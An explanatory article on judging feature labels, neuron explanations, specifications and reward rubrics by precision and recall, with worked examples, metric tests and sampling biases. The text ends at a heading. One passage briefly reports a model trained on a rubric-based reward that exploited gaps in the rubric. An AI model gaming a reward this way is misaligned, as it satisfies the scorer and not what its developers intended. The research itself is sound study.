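# Recall and precision in judging natural language descriptions of model concepts

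## What it means for a description to find all instances or only correct ones

Recall and precision measure how well a rule picks out the instances it should. Recall is the share of real instances that the rule finds. Precision is the share of the rule's picks that are real instances. Both measures are standard in document search and machine learning, and they also apply to a plain English sentence when someone uses it to sort cases.

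AI researchers and developers often write such sentences. A feature label is a short phrase for what one internal part of a model responds to, such as "legal clauses", an example from the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025). A behavioral specification is a developer's document on how a model should act; one line might read "decline requests for working malware". A reward rubric is a list of checkable criteria for a good response, which developers use to score a model's answers during training. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a criterion that asks for advice on acetaminophen dosage for a user who weighs 50 kg. An evaluation description accompanies a test and explains what it measures, for instance "this benchmark measures honesty".

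A model concept can be a pattern of activity, a way of behaving, a kind of good answer, or a trait. A description of the concept has low recall if it is too narrow and leaves out real instances, and low precision if it is too broad and includes other cases. Many descriptions both leave out real instances and include other cases.

### Features, labels and judges

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which are its internal activity. A feature is a part of that activity that is more or less active depending on the input. The simplest candidate for a feature is a single neuron, but neurons are hard to describe. Feldhus and Kopf explain that one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input, because models represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many of them.

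A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to pull this mixture apart. Its encoder converts the model's activity *x* at one point in a text into a long list of feature activations *f*₁, *f*₂, and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activity from that list:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *d*₁ is the direction in the model's activity that belongs to feature 1, and *b* is a constant. Training penalizes activation as well as poor reconstruction, so few features are active at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with up to about 34 million features, on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word).

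Labeling 34 million features by hand is impractical, so researchers show a language model some texts on which a feature is active and ask it for a label, a short phrase that covers them. A language model usually checks the label too. The research group EleutherAI developed a check called detection. For each feature, the group draws 50 texts on which the feature is active and 20 random texts on which it is not, shows a model the label with a few of the texts at a time, and asks which ones the feature is active on.

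A judge is a person or model that receives a description and a case and decides whether the case fits. Judges make mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared several models that grade answers against rubrics with the majority vote of three stronger models. On medical questions, the small model GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority on 82.9% of verdicts on individual criteria, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%. The cases a description picks out therefore always depend on how a particular judge reads it, and a careless judge can make a sound description look bad.

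### The two measures

We can sort any set of cases into four cells by whether each case is a real instance of the concept and whether a judge who follows the description would pick it.

| | Real instance | Not a real instance |
|---|---|---|
| **Picked** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Not picked** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

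These are the textbook formulas, and *VERaiPHY* (2026), a work on validating AI in physics, uses them to tell signal from background. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied them to labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treat a label as a prediction that the neuron will be active on strings that fit the label and inactive on the rest. Suppose the label is "years between 2000 and 2003". If the neuron is inactive on "2001", that is a false positive, which lowers precision. If it is active on "pizza", that is a false negative, which lowers recall.

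EleutherAI gives the hypothetical example of a feature that is active on "stop" only when it follows "don't" or "won't". (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) contains an earlier version with "don't stop" and "can't stop".) In an invented set of 1,000 texts, 40 contain "stop", once each. It follows "don't" in 10 of them and "won't" in 5, so the feature is active on 15 texts. "Stop" is a command in 20 texts: the 10 with "don't stop" and 10 others like "Stop at the corner."

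| Label | Picks | Correct picks | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 40 | 15 | 15/15 = 100% | 15/40 = 37.5% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 10 | 10 | 10/15 = 67% | 10/10 = 100% |
| "stop" as a command | 20 | 10 | 10/15 = 67% | 10/20 = 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 15 | 15 | 15/15 = 100% | 15/15 = 100% |

Precision and recall leave out true negatives by design. Plain accuracy, the share of all cases sorted correctly, counts them. When the base rate, the share of all cases that are real instances, is low, accuracy mostly measures how rare the concept is. The base rate here is only 1.5%, so although the label "the word 'stop'" sorts 975 of the 1,000 texts correctly, a label that fits no text would sort 985 correctly. Some researchers combine precision and recall into a single score such as F1, their harmonic mean.

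Real labels go wrong in the same ways. *SAGE* (2025) describes a feature in a small Qwen model with the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". In tests, the feature was inactive on "won't" and "don't", so the label was far too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles but had been labeled as third-person singular verbs. "Hates" is such a verb, so the label's recall may well be perfect, but texts written to fit the label did not activate the feature.

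One neuron that Huang and colleagues tested, labeled "days of the week", shows both errors. It is active on "Wednesday" but also on "Philadelphia", and it is inactive on "Thursday". Across 300 labels that an earlier scoring method had rated highly, they found an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50.

Activity comes in degrees, so deciding what counts as a "real instance" requires a cutoff. Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose strongest activations are essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker activations include other bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions. With a high cutoff, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" has nearly perfect recall. If every activation above zero counts, as Huang and colleagues chose for their neurons, the same label misses many instances. Neither cutoff is right in general, but recall figures that use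 different cutoffs are not comparable.

### When the feature is the detector

So far, the label has been the classifier and the feature's activity has been the truth. In much of the literature these roles are reversed, with the concept described in words as the truth and the feature as its detector. Reversing them swaps which ratio is called precision and which is called recall, but leaves the underlying counts unchanged.

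We can also treat the wording of the earlier label, "the word 'stop'", as the ground truth and judge the feature against it. The feature is active on 15 of the 40 texts that contain "stop", so its recall is 15/40. All 15 texts on which it is active contain the word, so its precision is 15/15. When we judge the label against the feature instead, recall is 15/15 and precision is 15/40. The other 25 texts, such as those with "bus stop", are false positives of the label and false negatives of the feature.

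In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether SAE features could reliably detect things such as bias or deceptive behavior. Their best-known case is a feature that is active on most tokens that begin with the letter S but inactive on "short", where a narrower feature for that word is active instead. They call this feature absorption and describe it as a hole in the feature's recall. When we judge the label "starts with S" instead of the feature, the same failure lowers the label's precision, because "short" fits the label but the feature is inactive on it.

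Other names are in circulation as well. In statistics, recall also goes by "sensitivity", and Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use that word for how often a feature is active on texts similar to those that activate it. A feature for harmful requests with low sensitivity is inactive on many harmful requests; a label reading "harmful requests" would then have low precision. (They measure sensitivity without a written label, so the match is only as good as the label's account of those texts.)

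"Specificity" is more confusing because it has two meanings. Templeton and colleagues use it for how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active, which is the label's recall. In the standard sense, used in *VERaiPHY*, it is the share of non-instances that a classifier correctly rejects. The two values can differ widely. For the label "'stop' after 'don't'", the concept is present in 10 of the 15 texts on which the feature is active, so specificity in the Templeton sense is 67%. The feature is inactive on 985 of the 990 texts without "don't stop", so its specificity in the standard sense is 99.5%.

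*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) adds "purity", which measures whether strong activations are exclusive to the concept. Purity is averaged over many cutoffs, so it only approximates the label's recall, but both measure how much of the feature's strong activation the label covers. In one example, a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" is labeled "belt". Its purity is high because its strong activations do involve belts. The label is too broad, which shows up in a different score, "clarity", because texts written from the label alone fail to activate the feature strongly.

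| Question | Label as classifier | Feature as detector | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the texts that fit the label, on what share is the feature active? | precision | recall | sensitivity (Tian and colleagues) |
| Of the texts on which the feature is active, what share fit the label? | recall | precision | specificity (Templeton and colleagues); roughly, purity (Puri and colleagues) |

The meaning of "all and only" also depends on the direction of the claim. Huang and colleagues evaluate the claim that a neuron is active on all and only the strings that fit the label. The "all" part fails when a string fits the label but the neuron is inactive, so it concerns the label's precision. A label that finds all the activations, however, has high recall. Conditional probabilities are the safest way to avoid this confusion. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) writes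 recall as P(concept | active) and precision as P(active | concept). From here on, both words refer to the description, with the real instances as the truth.

### Counting criteria or counting responses

Recall and precision are also ambiguous for rubrics, because one can count either a rubric's criteria or the responses it approves. *RubricRAG* (2026) compares an expert's rubric with a machine-written one line by line. Recall is the share of the expert's criteria that have a counterpart in the new rubric, and precision is the share of the new criteria that have a counterpart in the expert's. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) defines the two terms in the same direction but has a judge compare the rubrics as wholes and score each measure from 0 to 10. But a rubric also sorts responses, so one can equally count the responses it approves and check how many of them are good.

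In an example from *RubricCraft* (2026), a user asks for a Total column in one sheet of a workbook and wants the other sheets left alone. A plausible rubric requires that the column exists, that each total is the correct sum, and that no other sheet has changed. Two attempts get the same score, but only one keeps the totals up to date when someone later edits the figures. The user clearly cares about that, but no criterion covers it.

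Suppose the complete list has four criteria, the three above plus totals that update. The rubric's recall over criteria is 3/4 and its precision is 3/3. Now suppose that 100 attempts come in, 50 meet all three written criteria, and 30 of those 50 also have totals that update. All 30 good attempts pass the rubric, but so do 20 bad ones, so its recall over responses is 30/30 and its precision is 30/50. The missing criterion lowers recall when we count criteria and precision when we count responses.

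A superfluous criterion does the reverse, lowering precision over criteria and recall over responses. If a rubric has all four criteria plus a fifth that nobody asked for, such as a bold column heading, its recall over criteria is 4/4 and its precision is 4/5. If only 12 of the 30 good attempts have a bold heading, only those 12 pass, so the rubric's precision over responses is perfect but its recall drops to 12/30. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes both faults in the grading of software patches. Violations go uncounted when the rubric omits a requirement, and valid patches lose points when a criterion requires an implementation detail that the task left open.

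The reversal happens because a rubric's criteria are joined by "and". Skalnes and colleagues define a rubric's pass set as the responses that meet every criterion, so adding a criterion can shrink the set but never enlarge it. When items are joined by "or", as in the label "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", removing "won't" shrinks the set of picks, so recall falls whichever way one counts. Likewise, if a specification lists kinds of requests to decline, the rule fails to catch any kind missing from the list. In training, though, a rubric is seldom a strict pass-or-fail test. A response's score is usually the share of the total weight it earns, and a missing criterion then results in undeserved credit.

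Avoiding the words "recall" and "precision" has some merit. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), on medical benchmarks, uses the terms "missing criteria" and "misaligned/rigid" criteria instead. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, trace the same two faults to older work on educational testing, which distinguishes omissions that under-represent the intended content from extraneous requirements.

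Comparing criteria takes less work than comparing judgments of responses because it needs no responses, but it is an unreliable substitute. The result depends heavily on what counts as a match: Skalnes and colleagues saw the F1 of machine-written health rubrics drop from about 0.5 to as low as 0.1 when they required one criterion to logically entail the other. The expert's list is also only an attempt at a complete one. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) concludes that closer agreement with human-written rubrics does not necessarily bring better judgments of responses, because the human authors may have left out useful criteria.

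### Reporting and prescribing

All of these counts require a standard for which cases are real instances. For a feature label, that standard is the model itself, because the label describes a feature that already exists. Oikarinen and colleagues accordingly describe the goal as a human-interpretable approximation of the function from inputs to the unit's activation. Puri and colleagues likewise judge a description by what the feature encodes, even when that doesn't match the categories people would have chosen. If the "stop" feature is inactive on "bus stop", then the label "the word 'stop'" is wrong and should be rewritten.

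A behavioral specification prescribes what a model should do, so its author's intention determines which instances are real. For example, a developer who wants to keep a model from helping burglars might write "decline requests about opening locks". The real instances are the requests that the developer would, on reflection, want the model to decline. An apprentice locksmith's question about a practice lock is a false positive of the rule, and a question about how to silence a neighbor's alarm is a false negative. The model's actual responses don't affect the rule's precision or recall. If the model explains to a self-declared burglar how to pick a front door, the model has failed, but the rule still correctly covers that request.

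This makes the truth harder to establish. A researcher can run a feature over a million texts and see where it activates, but has to work out an intention case by case, from people who may disagree with each other or never have considered the case.

Rubrics are also prescriptive. In one training run by Mahmoud and colleagues, a model learned to answer medical questions for a rubric-based reward, with a fairly reliable judge. Afterwards, strong judges who were given the rubric mostly preferred the trained model's answers, while strong judges without it mostly preferred the answers of the model before training. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to failures that the rubric left unspecified. Judgments made without the rubric only approximate what the rubric's writers wanted. But if those judgments are roughly right, the rubric is the place to look for the error, because the model had moved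 toward what the rubric rewarded.

The same sentence can describe what a model does or specify what it should do. If a model writes malware on request, "The model declines requests for malware" is false in a test report, but in a specification the sentence stays as written and the model needs fixing. Chanin and colleagues' choice to treat the feature as a detector makes sense if the description is read as a specification. Someone who wants a detector for words that begin with S wants it to activate on "short", so a feature that is inactive on that word doesn't meet the specification.

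When an evaluation's name is broader than its test, whether the name or the test is at fault depends on when one asks. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, includes a score for feature absorption, which in principle can affect any general feature with more specific ones beneath it. The score comes from tasks about first letters, such as whether a word begins with S. "Feature absorption" is therefore too broad as a description of what the finished score covers. For someone building the next version, however, the name describes what the test should cover, so the test needs to change to match it.

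## What each criterion fails to notice

A useless label can score perfectly on either recall or precision alone. The label "any text at all" has perfect recall for every feature because it covers every text. Its precision equals the base rate, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) shows for any classifier that always answers yes. The "stop" feature is active on 15 of 1,000 texts, so the label's precision for that feature would be 1.5%. A label that merely quotes one of those 15 texts matches only that text, so it has perfect precision but a recall of 1/15.

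A criterion can miss ordinary mistakes in the same way. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a hypothetical neuron in an image model that is active only on pets. The test set has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Picks | Correct picks | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
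| animal | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" scores as high as "pet" on recall, and "dog" and "cat" score as high as "pet" on precision. The last column is intersection over union (IoU), TP / (TP + FP + FN), which is the number of images that are both picks and real instances divided by the number that are either or both. Only "pet" has a perfect IoU.

Many checks of neuron labels measure only recall or only precision. In perhaps the most common check, researchers show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits. This measures only recall. The raters never see the other images, so a label's score doesn't drop if it also fits thousands of those.

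The main advantage of this check is that it costs little. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues estimate that having three raters go through a whole image dataset would cost about $600 per label. Precision is also more vulnerable to careless raters, who were wrong on about 13% of images in a small trial. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 images show the concept, and a rater errs on 13% of those and 13% of the rest. The rater would pick 87 of the real instances and about 13,000 other images, so even a perfect label would seem to have a precision below 1%. The researchers cut the cost about 150-fold by choosing the most informative images and correcting for rater error.

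Checks that generate new images or texts from a label tend to have the opposite bias. They measure whether the neuron is active on inputs that fit the label, so a label can score very well even if it covers only a small part of the neuron's activity.

### Two tests for a metric

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two tests that any metric for judging descriptions should pass. Each test starts with a neuron, a concept that describes it correctly, and a dataset in which every input containing the concept is marked. (They call these marks "labels", hence the names of the tests.) Suppose again that 100 of 100,000 images are marked, and that the neuron is active on exactly those 100.

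The missing labels test erases each mark with a probability of one half, leaving about 50. This simulates a description that is too narrow, so recall drops to 50% while precision stays at 100%. The extra labels test adds marks to random other images until there are about 200. This simulates a description that is too broad, with 100% recall and 50% precision. A sound metric's score should fall in both tests. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in more than 90% of cases.

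The experiments tested 18 metrics on eight groups of units (neurons and other model parts that each have a single activation value) from image and language models, and on simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly. The table gives average results on the real units for some of the metrics.

| Metric | Definition | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 98.66% | 0% |
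| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 45.73% | 99.81% |
| Accuracy | share of all inputs sorted correctly | 23.79% | 70.37% |
| AUC | chance that a random real instance fits the description better than a random non-instance, with ties counting half | 94.96% | 59.18% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 93.68% | 99.82% |
| IoU | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 93.62% | 99.81% |
| Correlation | how closely activation and fit rise and fall together across all inputs | 99.41% | 99.92% |
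| Cosine similarity | the same calculation as correlation, but without first subtracting the averages | 99.45% | 99.26% |
| AUPRC | area under the curve of precision against recall as the cutoff for "fits" is lowered | 95.61% | 99.46% |

Recall can't fall in the extra labels test, because adding labels never removes one from an active input. Precision falls in nearly half of the missing labels cases, but only by chance. Random erasure removes correct and incorrect labels in equal proportion, so precision stays the same on average and rises about as often as it falls.

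Only the last five metrics in the table passed. Correlation here is Pearson's coefficient:

*r* = average of (*a* − *ā*)(*c* − *c̄*) / (*s*ₐ*s*_c)

where *a* is the activation on an input, *c* is how well the input fits the description, *ā* and *c̄* are their averages, and *s*ₐ and *s*_c are their standard deviations. It passes only if the inputs are a fair sample. It fails the extra labels test when half of the sample consists of the neuron's strongest activations.

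### Why rare concepts cause trouble

Accuracy and AUC fail mainly because most concepts are rare. As with the "stop" labels, the errors barely lower accuracy, which is 99.95% for the narrow description and 99.9% for the broad one in the example with 100 marks. Oikarinen and colleagues show that if a neuron matches its concept perfectly and the base rate is *γ*, accuracy falls by *γ*/2 in the missing labels test and by *γ* in the extra labels test. Both drops approach zero as the concept gets rarer, whereas F1 always falls by a third and IoU by a half.

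AUC drops more when a description is too narrow than when it is too broad. If a description misses half of the real instances, those instances tie with the non-instances, and AUC drops from 1 to 0.75. But if a description is too broad and half of its picks are wrong, AUC stays at 0.9995, because the 100 false picks are only about 0.1% of the non-instances.

The real units follow the same pattern. For detectors trained on an image model's activity, accuracy and AUC each fell in more than 90% of cases in both tests on a dataset of bird photographs where every concept appears in at least 5% of images. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each basic class makes up only 0.1% of the images. For the output neurons of a model trained on ImageNet, accuracy never fell by the required amount in the missing labels test, and AUC fell in only 30% of cases in the extra labels test.

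The choice between AUC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter, however rare the concept is. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the belief that AUPRC is always better for rare concepts as widespread and wrong. When a classifier ranks two neighboring cases in the wrong order, correcting the mistake raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top.

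I think their argument is compatible with the test results, and the broad description shows why. It picks 0.1% of the non-instances, and AUC depends on that rate. AUPRC in effect divides that rate by 0.2%, the share of all images that the description picks, which shows that half of the picks are wrong. The description is good enough for someone who only wants to remove irrelevant images, since it removes 99.9% of them. But people usually read a feature label as a claim about when the feature is active, and for that use the wrong picks matter.

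### What the tests leave open

Passing the two tests is a minimum requirement, as Oikarinen and colleagues stress. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls their framework a good starting point that still lacks rigorous theoretical analysis.

Some results were also weaker than the averages. For the output neurons of a model that classifies photographs of places, F1 and IoU fell in only 57% of the missing labels cases, well short of the 90% mark. The correct concept for a hidden neuron is unknown, so the tests used whichever class had the highest IoU with the neuron's activity, which may favor IoU and F1.

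A bigger limitation is that the errors are random. The extra marks land on unrelated images, whereas a person or model that writes too broad a label usually adds a coherent group, such as all bridges instead of only the Golden Gate Bridge. Oikarinen and colleagues tested coherent errors using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. For the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they replaced the random extra marks with those of the next broader class. Recall still never fell, while F1 and correlation fell in more than 99% of cases. In a similar test with narrower classes, recall fell in 93% of cases, F1 in 92% and precision in 44%.

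The results hold for at least one realistic kind of error, but each test makes a correct description worse in only one direction. Neither test covers a description with both errors, such as the label "'stop' as a command", which misses real instances and also includes cases that aren't instances.

### Neurons with a known concept

In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues asked whether each metric could find the right description among many wrong ones. They used units whose concept is known, mostly the output neurons of classifiers, each of which stands for one class. Each metric scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate concept. They then measured how consistently the correct pairings came out on top, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0. (The scale is itself an AUPRC, applied this time to the metrics.)

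Averaged over ten set-ups, recall reached 0.67, precision 0.80, F1 and IoU 0.81, AUPRC 0.84, cosine similarity 0.87 and correlation 0.88. F1 and IoU tie because they always rank descriptions in the same order, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

Recall's score varies widely between tests, which its average doesn't show. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as candidates, recall scored 0.999, as high as precision and F1. None of those classes contains another, so no candidate was a broader version of the right answer. When the candidates and units also included 400 broader classes, recall dropped to 0.08, precision to 0.86 and F1 to 0.88. Recall alone can therefore look like a good metric when none of the candidate descriptions is too broad.

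The experiment only weakly supports F1 over precision. The average gap is 0.01, and F1 did slightly worse than both precision and recall on the small language model GPT-2. Correlation has a clearer lead, probably because it uses the strength of each activation, while F1 requires a cutoff between active and inactive. Correlation also has a practical advantage over cosine similarity. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one model, cosine similarity's score fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other metrics' scores didn't change.

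All of this evidence comes from units with a known class, but the neurons and features that most need labels are inside the model. These may behave differently, because many respond to several unrelated things and some have no simple correct description. Correlation is a sensible default for comparing labels, and *LINE* (2026), a method for describing neurons in image models, uses it this way. But correlation's advantage on output neurons may not hold for hidden ones.

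### What a combined score hides

F1 is the best-known way to merge the two measures. It belongs to a family of scores called F-beta, in which *P* is precision and *R* is recall:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F-beta = (1 + *β*²)*PR* / (*β*²*P* + *R*)

The number *β* expresses how many times as important recall is as precision, and F1 is the case *β* = 1. The score equals precision at *β* = 0 and approaches recall as *β* grows. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces the idea to a 1979 textbook on document search by C. J. van Rijsbergen. The review finds little theoretical justification for the harmonic mean, but it is useful here because it stays close to the smaller of the two values. For the "stop" feature, "any text at all" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.015. The ordinary average is 0.51, while F1 is 0.03.

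In less extreme cases, F1 can give the same score to labels that fail in opposite ways. Suppose a feature is active on 90 of 100,000 texts and has two candidate labels.

| Label | Picks | Correct picks | Precision | Recall | F1 | F-beta with *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 50 | 45 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Broad | 162 | 81 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

When the narrow label fits, the feature is usually active, but the label misses half of the feature's activity. The broad label covers nearly all of the activity, but the feature is inactive in half of the cases that label fits. The narrow label needs to be widened, while the broad one needs an extra condition. An F1 of 0.64 doesn't show which change to make.

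The other four metrics that passed the tests also give the two labels the same score, or nearly the same. If both the judge and the feature give only yes-or-no answers, IoU is 0.47 for both labels. Cosine similarity is then the square root of *P* × *R*, or 0.67, and correlation is almost the same because the concept is so rare. AUPRC is close to *P* × *R*, or 0.45. The missing and extra labels tests require a metric to fall when a description gets worse in either direction, but not to show which direction.

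A different *β* separates these two labels but creates new ties. With *β* = 2, the narrow label scores the same as one with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.21. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) notes that F1 "necessarily loses information", and that F-beta still treats precision and recall as interchangeable once *β* has scaled them. The right *β* depends on how much each kind of error matters, which depends on what the description is for.

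F1 can favor precision over recall. Suppose a concept has 100 real instances among 100,000 texts. A label that matches all 100, but also 1% of the other texts, has a precision of 9% and an F1 of 0.17. A second label that matches only 20 of the instances and 100 other texts has a precision of 17% and an F1 of 0.18. F1 ranks the second label higher, as precision does, although that label misses four fifths of the instances.

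Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, prove that this happens systematically. For any fixed *β*, the F-beta ranking approaches the precision ranking as the base rate approaches zero. They also define the best compromise as the ranking that is equally far from the precision and recall rankings, counting swaps of adjacent items. Across 53 real sets of about 60 video-processing methods each, F1 agreed with the best compromise on an average of about 78% of the pairs that precision and recall rank differently. The problem should be smaller for good labels, since agreement was never below 88% in their simulations of classifiers that make relatively few errors of either kind.

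An F1 score also means little unless the base rate in the test set is known. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports F1 rather than accuracy for feature labels, but calculates it on sets of 50 texts with the feature active and 50 without. On such a set, the label "any text at all" has a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. On ordinary text, if the feature is active on one text in 1,000, the same label has an F1 of 0.002.

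### Whether one number can be enough

A single F1 score is enough when it is close to 1, because neither precision nor recall can be lower than F1 / (2 − F1), which equals IoU. If F1 is 0.95, both are at least 0.90. If F1 is 0.64, either could be as low as 0.47 while the other is 1. Few labels score high enough for this bound to be useful. Even the highly rated ones that Huang and colleagues tested fell far short on average.

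A single score is also reasonable when a program has to rank thousands of candidate labels to choose one, and correlation is a good choice on present evidence. If one of the two measures is already known, reporting the other is enough. For example, if the label is "any text that contains a digit" and a search of the data confirms that the feature is never active without one, only precision remains in question.

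Even together, precision and recall can miss a label's failure to distinguish between features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) discusses a set of existing labels in which 101 features share the explanation "plural nouns". That label might have respectable precision and recall for each feature and still not help tell them apart. The paper therefore proposes an additional score for how well a label distinguishes its feature from those with the most similar activity.

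Someone who has to rely on a description or improve it needs more than a middling combined score. Precision and recall are already available whenever someone calculates F1, so reporting them requires no extra calculation. A report that gives both, along with the base rate of the test set, lets a reader work out any F-beta score. A reader can't recover precision and recall from F1 alone, because many different pairs produce the same score.

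## How the choice of test cases decides which errors appear

A test can reveal only the errors that occur in its cases. The decision researchers Klayman and Ha (1987) argue in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that much of what others had called "confirmation bias" is better understood as a positive test strategy, a tendency to test cases that people expect, or already know, to have the property of interest.

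Someone checking a description can sample the cases it predicts will have a property or the cases known to have it. Each predicted case is either correct or a false positive, so a sample of these measures precision but contains no misses. Each known case is either found or missed by the description, so a sample of these measures recall but contains no false positives.

The example feature is active on 15 of 1,000 texts, those in which "stop" follows "don't" or "won't". If we check the label "'stop' after 'don't'" only on the ten texts it matches, we find no errors, because it fails only on the five texts with "won't stop". We also find none if we check the label "the word 'stop'" only on the 15 active texts, because its 25 false positives are all inactive texts. Adding five random inactive texts to this second check would reveal at least one of those false positives only about 12% of the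 time.

### Simulation on top and random texts

The first large effort to label neurons automatically used such a mixture. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. They ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and based each label on the 20 texts that activated the neuron most, according to *Automated Interpretability*, Bau Lab's course summary of the method.

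The labels were scored by simulation, in which a language model reads a label and a text and predicts how active the neuron is on each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations, calculated over all the tokens of ten texts together. Five of the texts contain the neuron's strongest activations and five are random. Random texts alone would make a poor test because, as Bau Lab notes, neurons are rarely active.

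The five top texts can reveal misses only among the neuron's strongest activations. False positives can appear on other tokens of the top texts or in the five random texts, but a few hundred tokens seldom include a near miss. EleutherAI therefore describes simulation as biased toward recall. For example, a simulator given the label "the word 'stop'" could predict activity on every "stop" and still reach a high correlation. Correlation passed the extra labels test on fair samples, but half of the texts here were chosen for their high activations.

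Some versions of the method make false positives even harder to find. In the protocol from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), GPT-3.5 simulates a feature on five highly activating fragments of 64 tokens and five random ones, but the feature's activation must vary within each random fragment. The feature is therefore active somewhere in all ten fragments. A label could wrongly fit any number of texts where the feature is inactive without affecting its score.

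In a post with the same title as the paper, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, meaning that GPT-4 judged each label to explain most of what the neuron does when it is most active. Read literally, this describes recall on strong activations. We can't tell from it how often the neuron is inactive on text that fits the label.

### A second test of the best labels

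Huang and colleagues tested these labels separately for each error. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all neurons.

To look for false positives, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence. To look for misses, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each fit the label. In a manual check, over 95% of the sentences were valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, which a simple program could check instead. The researchers removed incorrect and ambiguous sentences.

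On these two sets, the labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. Labels from randomly chosen other neurons had an F1 of zero, so the original labels contained real information. But many failed on ordinary examples. A neuron labeled "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on "1959" but not on "2003". Another, supposedly for reflexive pronouns, was active on "themselves" but not on "herself".

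The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation scores. The correlation may be weak partly because all 300 simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and simulation scores may still separate good labels from very poor ones. Among the best-rated labels, however, a higher simulation score did not indicate a better label.

Huang and colleagues use a simple example to explain how a bad label can get a perfect score. Suppose that a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If a test contains the two years equally often, the label's precision is 50%. In simulation, the five top texts all contain "2000", and the label predicts them correctly. The error appears only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a share *p* of all texts contains "2001", the probability of that is

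1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", only about 0.5% of tests will reveal that the label is half wrong.

Huang and colleagues' precision of 0.64 is based on GPT-3.5's list, which gives each phrase equal weight, however common it is. If "2000" appears nine times as often as "2001" in ordinary text, the label's precision there is 90%. The 0.64 is therefore closer to the share of *kinds* of phrases that the label gets right than to how often its picks would be right in running text. The share of kinds may be more useful to someone who wants to know what a label means.

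Training a simple classifier on the combined activity of neurons with similar labels raised the average F1 from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16. Randomly chosen neurons improved even more, from 0.29 to 0.69, so most of the gain had little to do with the labels.

A separate experiment tested whether the model uses the neurons as their labels suggest. If a neuron represents years, one can run the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but give the neuron the activation it has for a different year. The model's answer should then change to match that other year. Huang and colleagues found little or no such effect for the labels they tested. Neither recall nor precision would detect this problem, because a label can match a neuron's activity perfectly even if the model doesn't use that neuron. The model may still represent years across many neurons at once, which Huang and colleagues think is likely.

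### Detection and fuzzing

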